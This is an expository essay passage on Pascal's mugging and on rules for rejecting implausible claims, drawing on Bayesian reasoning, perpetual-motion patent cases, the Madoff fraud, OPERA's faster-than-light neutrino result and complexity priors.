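A lottery shows why they are right. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number out of ten million, and gets such numbers right 99 times in 100. The chance that this particular number won is one in ten million, which is much smaller than the chance of a misprint. But a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, so the chance of this exact misprint is only about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore nearly a billion, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the report. The reader should be 99% confident in it, however many tickets there were.

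Price's reply works only if an error is no more likely to produce the reported number than any other. If a stranger says that his own ticket has won and that he needs $500 to collect the prize, the calculation changes, because a swindler would always name his own ticket rather than choose a number at random. Price's argument doesn't help the mugger for the same reason, since a person who wants a wallet would make just this kind of false promise of great wealth.

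Even very strong evidence may not make a claim believable. In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed an experiment in which a woman tried to tell by telepathy which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times out of 37,100, when guessing would give about 7,420. The probability of getting that score by luck is around 10⁻¹³⁹. Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy, because the experimenters might have made errors or someone might have cheated.

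Suppose the prior for telepathy is 10⁻¹², the prior for a trick or an error is 10⁻³, and either would account for the score equally well. The score rules out luck but leaves the odds between the other two explanations at a billion to one in favour of a trick or an error. Credence in a trick or an error rises from one in 1,000 to near certainty, while credence in telepathy rises only to about one in a billion. Another 37,100 cards under the same conditions would not raise credence in telepathy further. The experimenters would have to change the conditions to make cheating and mistakes less likely.

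This affects the third test, whether strong evidence can move the agent. If the mugger correctly described the contents of Pascal's wallet, Pascal should conclude that the man had probably picked his pocket earlier. A conjuror couldn't tear open the sky, but Pascal might be hallucinating. If his prior is 10⁻⁹ for such a hallucination and 10⁻¹⁶ for the powers, seeing the sky open raises his probability that the powers are real to at most about one in ten million. He would need evidence that a hallucination couldn't easily produce, such as recordings that other people had checked. So evidence can move him, but more slowly than if magic and luck were the only explanations.

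Jaynes's argument explains why a person shown a miracle may remain unconvinced, but it does not stop an unconvinced agent from paying anyway. In Bostrom's story, Pascal hands over his wallet at odds of one in 10 quadrillion.

### Does credence fall as fast as the promise grows?

On one view, Pascal's mistake was to state his odds first. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) introduces the mugging through simple games. In the first, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody wants to go first. In the second, one player names a number n, the other names a number m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the second player wins whenever m is greater than n. The mugger plays it with Pascal by asking for a probability, 1/n, and then naming a reward, m.

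*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, reports that Baumann finds it extremely implausible for Pascal's credence to be independent of the reward. Pascal should believe a promise of 1,000 happy days less than a promise of ten, so he should hear the offer before giving any odds. He did this with the promises of money, and so kept his wallet.

The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that magic is different from money, which a man can run out of. If the mugger can grant any finite amount of happiness, a quadrillion days may be no harder for him than ten. Pascal's credence in the promise then depends mainly on how likely he thinks it is that the magic exists, which is the same however many days the mugger promises.

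One commenter on the post replied with the example of a card trick. Suppose Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver on any promise he makes at one in 10³⁰, and the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal should now expect him to deliver, perhaps with a probability of 80%. The first figure was an average over promises Pascal hadn't heard yet, so he has to revise it when he hears the actual one. Another commenter answered that the mugger doesn't need magic to do a card trick, and that the probability that magic exists still applies to promises that do need it.

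Pascal should revise his odds when he hears the mugger's promise, but they may not fall far enough to offset the size of the promised reward. If he has any fixed credence above zero that the mugger can and will deliver every finite amount, his credence in each particular promise can never fall below it, so the mugger only has to name a large enough number. Pascal could give that hypothesis a credence of exactly zero, but then no evidence could raise it, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. This would matter less than it seems, because he could still give a positive credence to every finite limit on the mugger's powers, as long as those credences shrank quickly as the limit grew.

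Hiller and Hasan let Pascal try this. He says that his credence in a promise of x happy days is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The promise is never worth more than a millionth of a day, however large x is. The mugger then brings in his Boss, who claims that for a promise of x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will each promise Pascal x days. Pascal gives this story a credence of 10⁻¹⁸. But if x is 100, there are about 10³⁰ colleagues, and the expected reward is more than 100,000 days even after multiplying by 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal had lowered his credence for larger promises but had forgotten that many promises can add up.

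Pascal can fix this with a new formula in which his credence falls exponentially with the size of the offer. The mugger objects that Pascal's only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet, and that he will need another if the Boss makes a bigger claim. Pascal admits this. Once he has heard an offer, he can always find a function that lets him refuse it, but he wanted one he could defend beforehand.

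Branwen's essay compares three rates at which credence might fall as the promised reward grows. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, some promise will always be large enough to make the agent pay. If it falls at the same rate or faster, an agent that refuses a small promise will also refuse a large one. Branwen prefers the same rate, because a faster fall would let the mugger change the agent's answer by dividing up the deal. An agent might refuse to pay $20 for one large reward but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for small ones, even though the totals are the same. The example is weaker if the rewards are due one at a time, since an agent that has paid a penny and received nothing has reason to trust the mugger less.

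Pascal can't work out which rate is right from the size of the promise or the character of the speaker. He would need a reason why anyone is unlikely to have so much power over so many lives, and fixed penalties on large claims are attempts to provide that reason.

### An imagined mugger with the opposite terms

For every mugger who rewards payment, Pascal can imagine a being who rewards refusal. Yudkowsky rejected this answer because the two possibilities might not balance exactly, but Hiller and Hasan have a more careful version of it. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that if Pascal keeps his wallet, someone else in the alley could give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he turned the mugger down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but it is hardly more outlandish than his own offer. His trick was to mention one remote possibility that favours paying and none of those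 that favour refusing.

On the stranger's advice, Pascal may ignore a small probability only if the other option carries an equally probable and equally valuable possibility. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if he hands it over, or into his own if he keeps it, and he has no reason to think either more likely. But he should not ignore an ordinary danger, such as the mugger knocking him out in the next few seconds. The chance of this happening at any particular instant is minute, but stepping back lowers it at every instant, so Pascal should step back.

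This rule does well on the second test. Refusing the warlord's offer brings no matching chance that she will hand over the medicine, so an agent following the rule would still play her game.

The mugger's promise gives Pascal a reason to favour paying, since people tend to keep their word. Hiller and Hasan's stranger argues that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, but concedes that if the two sides were not equal, perhaps Pascal should pay. The mugger's request for a wallet may well be evidence against his powers, as Hiller and Hasan say, but if he has them, paying is still more likely than refusing to bring the reward. The two sides would be equal only if silent benefactors who reward refusal made up the whole difference, and nobody has shown that they would.

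Some muggings do not depend on the speaker. In Balfour (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no magic powers and relies instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. The descendant may distrust him completely, but the argument would be just as good or bad if it came from a book. Hiller and Hasan say their reply works here only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people have counterparts on the other side. They think at least some do.

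### Refusal as a policy

People may also refuse because, if they pay one mugger, they have no reason to refuse anyone else who makes the same claim. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if each $10 bought a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the reward, a person with all the money in the world would still have a 94% chance of going broke before winning.

The argument for a policy of refusal works much better against threats than against offers. If everyone knows that the victim of Yudkowsky's mugger never gives in to threats, a mugger gains nothing by making one, so the policy protects the people he would have threatened. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a trade. If he is honest, a policy of refusal doesn't remove any danger, and Pascal just misses out on the reward.

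Planning ahead doesn't make an expected-utility maximiser refuse either. Russell has Pascal choose today how he will respond to any mugger he meets tomorrow. For each way the mugger might look, Pascal considers how likely he would then think it that the man is honest, and what reward he would be offered. Whenever the expected reward is worth more than the wallet, the best plan is to pay. Pascal would choose this plan even though he can foresee that he will probably lose every wallet he ever owns, because he values a minute chance of an enormous reward more than all of them. Even the policy against threats is not quite safe, because some mugger might carry out his threat whatever policy Pascal had, and a tiny credence in such a mugger is enough to restart the calculation.

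Rupert (2018), in *No, I won't go there*, suggests treating vulnerability to exploitation as a warning sign in itself. The idea comes from research on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Suppose the method buys and sells bets on those statements at prices equal to its probabilities. It is a good logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can exploit it indefinitely. Similarly, an agent could ask whether a habit of accepting a certain kind of argument would let others take advantage of it, whether or not anyone is trying to. If so, it would think longer before acting. Rupert speculates that natural selection gave people a similar habit, which would explain why the mugger's reasoning feels suspicious even to those who can't find the flaw.

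This describes the human reaction well, but it is a proposal for research and not yet a criterion. Rupert does not define which arguments are exploitable. An agent that stops to think about the mugger's offer still needs a reason to reject it afterwards.

### People who do pay

Many people accept offers they should have refused. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. Of those who reported a fraud, 38% said they had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. We can't infer from these figures how often people's suspicion fails, because most people who delete a fraudulent message never report it, and many victims don't report their losses. But the figures are reason enough not to treat human judgement as a standard that a machine only has to copy.

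The experiments on phantom costs suggest that fraud can succeed by including an explanation for a generous offer. The woman in the park made people less suspicious by giving a reason they could not check. Young similarly argues that a label such as "Black Friday" may reassure customers who would otherwise wonder why a shop's prices were so low. Fraudulent investment schemes also come with explanations for their returns, though regulators publish lists of warning signs that apply whether or not an investor believes the explanation.

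Some swindlers do the opposite and tell stories that almost nobody could believe. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to explain this in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). By then the story of the Nigerian prince with a fortune to share was already a joke, and a scammer could easily have named another country. He argued that sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time. Most people who answer a believable email will become suspicious before they send any money, wasting the scammer's effort. An absurd email puts these people off at the start.

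In Herley's model the scammer's profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

where N is the number of people who get the email and d is the fraction of them who would eventually pay. Of those who would pay, a fraction t reply, and each brings in G. Of everyone else, a fraction f reply, and each costs C in wasted effort. When d is very small, the second term dominates unless f is very small too.

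Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, of whom ten would eventually pay $2,000 each. The numbers of replies below are invented to illustrate the model.

| Story | Replies from people who would pay | Replies from everyone else | Profit if a wasted reply costs $20 | Profit if a wasted reply costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 8 | 10,000 | −$184,000 | $15,000 |
| Absurd | 5 | 100 | $8,000 | $9,990 |

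When wasted replies are expensive, only the absurd story is profitable, even though it loses three of the eight victims. Herley's argument is a mathematical model, not a study of what scammers think, and some scammers may be copying one another. But if he is right, people who laugh at the prince are doing what the scammer wants, and their refusal shows little about how well they would judge a story designed to convince them.

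The last column shows what happens if the conversations become cheap, for instance because software writes the replies. The believable story then earns more, and swindlers have less reason to sound absurd. An agent that had learned to recognise fraud by its absurdity would miss more frauds.

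## Physical and economic limits written as rules

A buyer can reject a machine that is said to run forever without considering the seller's motives, because the claim contradicts what physicists know about energy. Claims like this seem the easiest to write rules for, since physicists have already stated the limit as an equation. Economists have a similar argument about investments that promise high returns without risk.

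### Energy in and energy out

According to the law of conservation of energy, energy can change form, but nothing can create or destroy it. For any device over any period,

energy in = energy out + increase in stored energy

A battery-powered fan can run for hours with no energy input because it uses stored energy. A machine that ends each cycle in its starting state doesn't deplete any stored energy, so its total energy output over a cycle equals its input. Some of that output is always waste heat. The machine's *efficiency*, its useful output divided by its input, therefore can't exceed 100%. The Los Angeles Times (1987) explained that an inventor who claims more is claiming perpetual motion, whatever he calls the machine, because he could feed the output back into the input and the machine would run itself with energy to spare.

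Some plausibility checks need only one subtraction. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office considered an application in which a boiler supplied 3 to 4 kilowatts to a turbine that was supposed to produce 373 kilowatts, which left about 370 kilowatts with no source.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out some machines that do conserve energy. One way to state it is that heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. It follows that an engine can't turn all the heat it draws from a hot source into work, but has to release some of it to something colder. The largest fraction it can turn into work is

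1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. Suppose an inventor proposes to drive a ship with heat from seawater. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, so conservation of energy is no objection. But if the surface is at 20°C (293 K) and the coldest water within reach is at 5°C (278 K), the engine can turn at most 5% of the heat into work. If it can reach only the surface water, it can do no work at all.

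### What a patent examiner may demand

Patent examiners apply these limits to inventors' claims. US law grants patents only for useful inventions, and an invention that can't do what its inventor claims is not useful under the *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* in the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual.

Patent examiners must accept an applicant's statement of fact about what an invention does unless they have evidence that would give a skilled person a legitimate reason to doubt it. To reject the claim, an examiner has to show that someone of ordinary skill in the field would more likely than not find it not credible. The applicant can reply with arguments, test results or expert statements. The examiners' manual lists some inventions that failed this test, including a perpetual motion machine, a cold fusion process and a device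 for changing the taste of food with a magnetic field, but under its guidance, examiners should not treat the list as an automatic rule.

The manual also quotes a 1956 court decision, *In re Chilowsky*, on how much evidence an applicant needs. The amount can depend on whether the invention fits established scientific principles, but the final degree of certainty should be the same in every case. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which a claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence to reach the same credence.

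Patent applicants can usually choose how to prove that a device works. The USPTO does not ordinarily require a model except in cases involving perpetual motion, according to *Disclosure*, another chapter of its manual.

### Newman's machine

In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". According to the trial court's decision in *Newman v. Quigg* (Jackson, 1988), his devices consisted of a heavy magnet that turned inside or beside a huge coil of copper wire, up to 55 miles long in one model. Batteries supplied the power. Newman said the device released energy from its own matter, in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc².

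The practical way to test this was to measure the energy going in and coming out. Weighing the machine could not have worked, because an extra kilowatt for a year would use up only about a third of a milligram of matter, in a device weighing hundreds of kilograms.

The Patent Office's appeal board rejected the application in 1982 without doing so. The board held that the examiner only had to point out that the invention contradicted known scientific principles, and that Newman then had to show either that it didn't or that the principles were wrong. Newman had cited Einstein but had given the board no evidence that his machine converted mass into energy.

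Newman sued, and the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to review the evidence. In *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit recounts that several reports from universities and elsewhere seemed to show the device putting out more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The master doubted Newman's theory but called the evidence for his results "overwhelming", because no factual evidence contradicted it. He concluded that Newman was entitled to a patent if he met the other legal requirements.

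The master compared the tests of this machine only with each other and gave too little weight to the record of every other machine, which is the reason for starting with a very low prior. He may also have underestimated how easily the testers could go wrong. The device produced irregular pulses with sharp spikes. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), who tested it for the National Bureau of Standards, noted in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* that many instruments can't measure such pulses correctly. Several laboratories using unsuitable meters could all make the same mistake.

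Hebner and his colleagues had a device to test only because the court ordered Newman to hand one over. They measured input and output power with at least two methods. The efficiency readings ranged from 27% to 77%, but the highest came from a method that overstated the output, and correcting for this lowered it to 67%. In every condition, the device put out less power than it took in.

Newman's side disputed what should count as output. A physicist who testified for him included the heat from the coil, the friction in the bearings and high-frequency "back spikes" of current, which he thought might be recharging the batteries. The Bureau had filtered out the spikes to get accurate readings, but Hebner and colleagues had also found that the power this removed from the input measurement was less than 3% of the rest, and that power was flowing out of the batteries, not into them.

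Judge Jackson accepted the Bureau's results. Newman had refused, on his lawyer's advice, to tell the testers where to measure the output, and neither he nor a representative had attended the tests. Jackson found that, at best, the machine might run longer on its batteries than other motors, for reasons nobody had explained, but this was not the invention Newman wanted to patent. The appeal court upheld the decision in 1989.

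### Why a sure profit should not last

*Arbitrage* is a set of trades that costs nothing to set up, cannot lose money and might make a profit. Suppose people can borrow at 5% a year and someone sells an investment that is truly guaranteed to pay 12%. Anyone could borrow $1 million, invest it and keep $70,000 after a year at no risk. Everyone who noticed would want to do the same, so the seller would soon have more money than he could use. He could then offer a lower rate and still attract enough, which would close the gap. It is also hard to see why he would offer 12% when he could borrow at 5% himself.

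The no-arbitrage limit is weaker than conservation of energy because it depends on people noticing a price gap and being able to trade on it. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell divided their joint profits 60 to 40 for most of the twentieth century, but for years their share prices strayed far from that ratio. A trader who bet on the gap closing could lose money if it widened first. Even so, an ordinary investor has good reason to doubt any sure profit that professionals have not taken.

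Financial regulators give the public similar advice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes a list of warning signs of a *Ponzi scheme*, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The signs are high returns with little or no risk, returns that stay steady whatever the market does, unregistered investments, unlicensed sellers, secretive or complex strategies, paperwork problems and difficulty getting money out. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also warns about unexpected calls, flattery and pressure to decide quickly. A program could look up a seller's licence or calculate how steady a return has been, but someone would have to define "secretive" before it could check for secretive strategies.

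### Markopolos's calculations

The financier Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until December 2008. Harry Markopolos, who worked at an investment firm that had sold a similar product, had tried for years to convince the SEC that Madoff's returns were impossible. He had no inside information and argued mostly from arithmetic.

His submission to the SEC (2001) describes the strategy Madoff claimed to follow. The fund bought 30 to 35 large stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of big American companies. It then sold *call options* on the index, which give the buyer the right to buy at a set price, and bought *put options*, which give the right to sell at a set price. Selling calls brought in fees but gave up large gains, and owning puts limited large losses. Between the two set prices, the fund should still have risen and fallen with the market.

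The reported returns did neither. Their correlation with the wider S&P 500 index was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two move exactly together. In August 1998, the index fell by 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. Over 87 months, the market had 26 losing months and Madoff reported 3.

Luck is a poor explanation for that record. If the fund had been as likely as the market to lose money in any month, and the months were independent, the chance of three or fewer losses would be about 3 in 10 billion. The first assumption is too strict, because the fees from selling calls would turn some small losses into gains. Even if the strategy halved the chance of a loss, the probability would be only about 1 in 2,000.

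Markopolos also compared the fund with Gateway, a public mutual fund that used a similar strategy. The figures are returns in per cent.

| Year | Madoff | Gateway | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 1994 | 13.1 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 37.6 |
| 1996 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| 1997 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 33.4 |
| 1998 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 28.6 |
| 1999 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
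| Annualised | 15.6 | 10.3 | 19.6 |

Dividends could not explain the difference, since the stocks in the S&P 100 paid only 0.94% a year. That left the options, and Markopolos doubted that there were enough of them. On 2 May 2000 investors held 102,745 call contracts on the index, each covering 100 times its value of 776.75. Together these covered

102,745 × 100 × 776.75 ≈ $8.0 billion

of stock, and the puts covered about $9.5 billion. Madoff's strategy needed calls and puts that each matched the value of his shares. Markopolos thought that between $3 billion and more than $7 billion was invested in it, so Madoff would have had to sell between three-eighths and seven-eighths of all the calls in existence. Other traders would have noticed anyone that big and taken advantage of him. Markopolos added that getting the correlation down to 0.06 would have required more options still. The fund later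 grew, and *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports his testimony that Madoff's stated positions were several times larger than the whole exchange-traded market.

The calculation assumes that Madoff used an exchange. Banks also sell options privately, so an investigator would have had to ask them whether they had traded with him. Markopolos also told the SEC that Madoff might be incredibly talented or lucky, or that the returns might be real but come from something else, such as *front-running* (trading ahead of customers' orders). Front-running would also have been a reason to investigate.

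Many people took the record as a sign of skill. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reported that a fund investing through Madoff would rank first among 41 comparable funds for return relative to volatility. When Markopolos sent the SEC a new version in 2005, with 29 warning signs according to CNN Money, the staff considered his motives. In emails between Lamore, Nee and colleagues (2005), one examiner wrote that the informant wanted to make money by exposing a fraud and was on "a fishing expedition". Markopolos did want a reward, but that did not affect how many options existed.

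### Two rules for a programmer

For devices, a programmer might write the following rule. Draw a boundary around the device and add up the energy that crosses it during a complete cycle. Reject the claim if

useful energy out > energy in

or, for an engine that runs on heat, if

work out / heat in > 1 − T_cold / T_hot

The program needs the system boundary, the energy that enters in each form, the useful output and, for a heat engine, the two temperatures. If the device doesn't return to its starting state, the program also needs the change in stored energy. It implicitly assumes a closed system, meaning here that no energy enters except what the programmer has listed. Newman's case shows that the programmer must also decide what counts as output before anyone takes a measurement.

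For offers, the rule could use the buyer's sure gain:

G = V − P(1 + r)^t − c

The agent rejects an offer if the buyer's sure gain, G, is above zero. To find G, take V, the least the buyer is certain to receive after t years, and subtract both c, the cost of carrying out the deal, and the amount the price P would grow to over the same period at r, the yearly interest rate on a safe investment. For example, if someone guarantees $1,120 in a year for $1,000 today, the safe rate is 5% and the paperwork costs $10, then G is $1,120 − $1,050 − $10 = $60, so the agent refuses.

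This rule tacitly assumes that the market is competitive, so other people could buy and resell until the gain disappeared; that the seller knows what the thing is worth; and that the seller gets nothing from the deal except the price.

V is the hardest quantity to supply. Madoff's investors relied on his record, and an agent that took V from that record would be trusting figures he had invented. If the agent counted only what was certain, V would be close to zero and the rule would never reject him. Markopolos's count of the options avoids this problem because he compared Madoff's description of his trades with figures from an exchange that Madoff didn't control. A programmer could add that check as another rule that rejects any strategy needing more of something than exists.

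These rules come closer than the patent manual to passing the fourth test, which excludes reliance on a person's judgement. Under the manual, an examiner asks what "a person of ordinary skill in the art" would believe, so a program would need somebody to stand in for that person. With these rules, somebody still has to draw the boundary and estimate V.

### True claims that the rules reject

A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. If the programmer lists only the electricity as input, the pump appears to be 300% efficient, and the agent rejects a machine that millions of people have at home. This input list wrongly treats the pump as a closed system, when it uses the electricity to move the other two units of heat indoors from the air or ground outside. Once the programmer includes that heat, the total input equals the output.

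The second law still sets a limit. The most heat a pump can deliver per unit of electricity is

T_hot / (T_hot − T_cold)

The most heat a heat pump can deliver per unit of electricity is the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. For a house at 20°C and outdoor air at 0°C, this is 293 / 20, or nearly 15. An agent that knows the formula can accept a pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity and reject one claimed to deliver 20. Newman also said that his machine drew on a source other people had left out. Engineers can measure the air cooling as it passes through a heat pump, but nobody found any sign of energy coming from Newman's copper.

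Electricity can also have a negative price, which means the seller pays the buyer to take it. Germany's wholesale price was below zero for more than 400 hours in 2024. On a sunny or windy day, power stations may produce more electricity than anyone needs. Some would lose more money by shutting down and restarting than by paying people to take their power, and some wind and solar farms earn a subsidy for each unit they sell. An agent that valued the electricity at its usual price would calculate a large, certain gain and wrongly reject the offer as a trick.

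The assumption of a competitive market where anyone can buy and resell failed here. A trader can keep cheap wheat in a barn until the price recovers, but electricity is expensive to store, and few people have large batteries. Those who do can profit from negative prices. As more people install batteries, that profit should shrink, much as the argument about arbitrage implies.

A shop that gives away cubes of cheese loses money on each one. The customer pays nothing for something worth perhaps 50 cents, so the offer rule rejects the deal. The shop is informed and the market is competitive, but the deal is not self-contained, because the shop expects some customers to buy a whole cheese. The free cube is part of the cost of selling it. To repair the rule, the programmer would have to include the seller's later income, which the buyer usually can't see.

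An uninformed seller can also offer a real bargain. In 2007 someone paid $3 for a Chinese bowl at a yard sale in New York State. The bowl was about a thousand years old, and Sotheby's sold it in 2013 for $2.2 million. A buyer who knew what it was worth and followed the rule would not have bought it.

Each rejection was reasonable given the information in the rule, and a programmer could correct it after learning what was missing. Written criteria raise the more general problem of whether anyone could list all the exceptions beforehand. When a claim breaks a limit, an agent can at least look for the missing quantity before dismissing the claim. It could ask the installer where the extra heat comes from and check the answer with a thermometer.

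### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A programmer also has to decide whether a limit is an absolute bar or just very strong evidence against any claim that breaks it. With an absolute bar, the agent gives such a claim a credence of zero. Otherwise it gives the claim a tiny credence, which enough evidence could raise.

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that they had apparently measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. They had timed the particles, which pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The estimated uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The team had spent months looking for a mistake and asked other physicists to help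 find one.

An agent that treated the speed of light as an absolute limit would have decided at once that something was wrong with the experiment, and one that treated the limit as strong evidence would have come to almost the same conclusion. Suppose the second agent's prior was one in a billion that neutrinos could travel faster than light, and one in 100 that the experiment had an unnoticed timing fault of about the right size. Both would explain the result equally well, so a fault would still be ten million times more likely.

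In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out an error in matching the arrivals to long pulses, but it was little check on the clocks and cables, which had not changed. As Jaynes pointed out about the telepathy experiment, repeating a test under the same conditions repeats its faults.

An exploding star seen in 1987 provided more useful evidence. Its light and neutrinos had travelled about 168,000 light years and reached Earth within hours of each other. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by one part in 40,000. At that speed, the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light. The star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive.

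In early 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock running slightly fast had offset part of this error. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, measured neutrinos arriving when light would have, and OPERA's corrected measurement agreed.

The two agents would have reached different conclusions only if other laboratories had confirmed the original result. Suppose each laboratory had its own equipment and a one in 100 chance of the same kind of fault. After four laboratories agreed, the chance that all of them had the fault would be one in 100 million, which is still ten times the prior for faster-than-light neutrinos. A fifth would make faster-than-light neutrinos the more likely explanation. The agent that ruled them out absolutely would still attribute the result to faulty cables, however many laboratories reported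 it.

An absolute bar is risky even if the law behind it is certain, because an agent applies the law together with a list of inputs and outputs, which may be incomplete. In 1903 the physicists Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gave off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, with no fuel that anyone could identify. The heat came from energy stored in the atoms, which nobody had listed, so the law of conservation of energy still held. An agent with an absolute bar on unexplained heat would have rejected a correct measurement.

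Treating the limits as strong evidence is enough for an agent to turn down ordinary inventors who ask for money, because the value of their machines is large but finite. The world spends roughly $10 trillion a year on energy, so a machine that made it free for 50 years would save about $500 trillion. If the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to the machine working, the expected savings are 50 cents, so the agent would not give the inventor five dollars.

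The limits also separate the warlord's snow from the magician's spell, as Kaczmarek wanted, but they don't solve the problem of Yudkowsky's mugger. If an agent gives his powers any fixed credence above zero, he can still claim stakes high enough to justify paying him. An agent that ruled out his powers entirely would keep refusing even after he demonstrated them by tearing open the sky.

The programmer could limit the number of people instead of the mugger's powers, but a limit based on our universe may not apply to the mugger's claim. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few for 3↑↑↑↑3 people to live in it at once. However, the mugger claims to simulate them from outside our universe, and nobody knows how large a computer there could be.

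## Priors that penalise complexity and large effects

The mugger can still name a bigger number even if energy and money are limited. To resist him, an agent would need a prior that falls as the number grows, for a reason it could state before hearing the offer.

### A prior that halves with every bit

The best-known general rule for setting priors comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the observations it predicts. A program k bits long gets a weight of about

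2⁻ᵏ

*Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) explains that Solomonoff imagined a machine that reads its program from a random string of zeros and ones. The chance that the string begins with a particular k-bit program is 2⁻ᵏ.

The complexity prior measures the length of the program needed to simulate a hypothesis, not the length of its description in English. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but *Pascal's Muggle* points out that a program simulating Thor's mind would be much longer than one for the equations of electromagnetism.

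In theory, the prior works very well for prediction. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an agent that uses it to predict a sequence some program could generate makes at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program in mistakes. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses a prior of this kind to maximise expected reward.

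Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to write as a program, including the laws of his universe, his reasons for making the offer and the number he names. This estimate is generous to him, since 1,000 bits is only 125 typed characters. The story then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

| Promise | Bits needed to cancel it | Expected value at 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ happy days | about 60 | 10⁻²⁸³ days |
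| A googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives | about 332 | 10⁻²⁰¹ lives |
| A googolplex of lives | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | a 1 followed by a googol minus 301 zeros |

A prior that penalises complexity easily handles the 10¹⁸ days of life offered by Bostrom's mugger. It fails if the mugger offers a googolplex days, because "ten to the power of a googol" takes only a few more symbols to write than "a googol", though the number is vastly larger. Most numbers of that size have no short description, but the mugger can choose one that does.

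Branwen suggests in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that 3↑↑↑↑3 may have a short description only because of the notation we use. Some languages would need an enormous program to produce it, and he guesses that the average over all languages is as long as the number itself. But changing the language changes the length of every description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. If the translator takes a million bits, the prior probability of the mugger's promise falls by at most a factor of about 2 to the power of a million, which is negligible next to 3↑↑↑↑3.

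### Sums that never settle

Yudkowsky's larger worry was that an agent with this prior could not calculate expected utilities at all. It can still make predictions, because no program can give an observation a probability above one. Each program therefore adds at most its weight to the total, and the weights sum to at most one. This limit doesn't apply to expected utilities, because utilities can be arbitrarily large.

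*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a family of programs that makes the sum grow without limit. Each program replays everything the agent has observed so far, so the evidence can't count against it. It then produces something valuable m↑↑↑m times. Apart from the digits of m, the programs are identical, so if the shared part is C bits long, their contributions to expected utility are roughly

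2⁻ᶜ × (m↑↑↑m) / m

m↑↑↑m is only 4 when m is 2, but when m is 3 it is a power tower of more than seven trillion threes. However small 2⁻ᶜ is, the contributions soon become enormous and keep growing.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result of this kind. In his model, the agent gives the environment a whole number and gets one back, without knowing the function that connects them. The result needs four conditions:

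- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these functions has a probability above zero.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of those probabilities.
- The size of the agent's utility, positive or negative, is always at least that of some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined.

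The proof uses the largest output that any of the first n programs produces before halting. No computable function can stay above this quantity for every n, because some program's output would eventually exceed the function. De Blanc turns the programs that produce these largest outputs into hypotheses that fit the agent's data and yield utility at least as large as the output. The reciprocals of the hypotheses' probabilities stay below a computable function, so the utilities exceed them infinitely often. Each time, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

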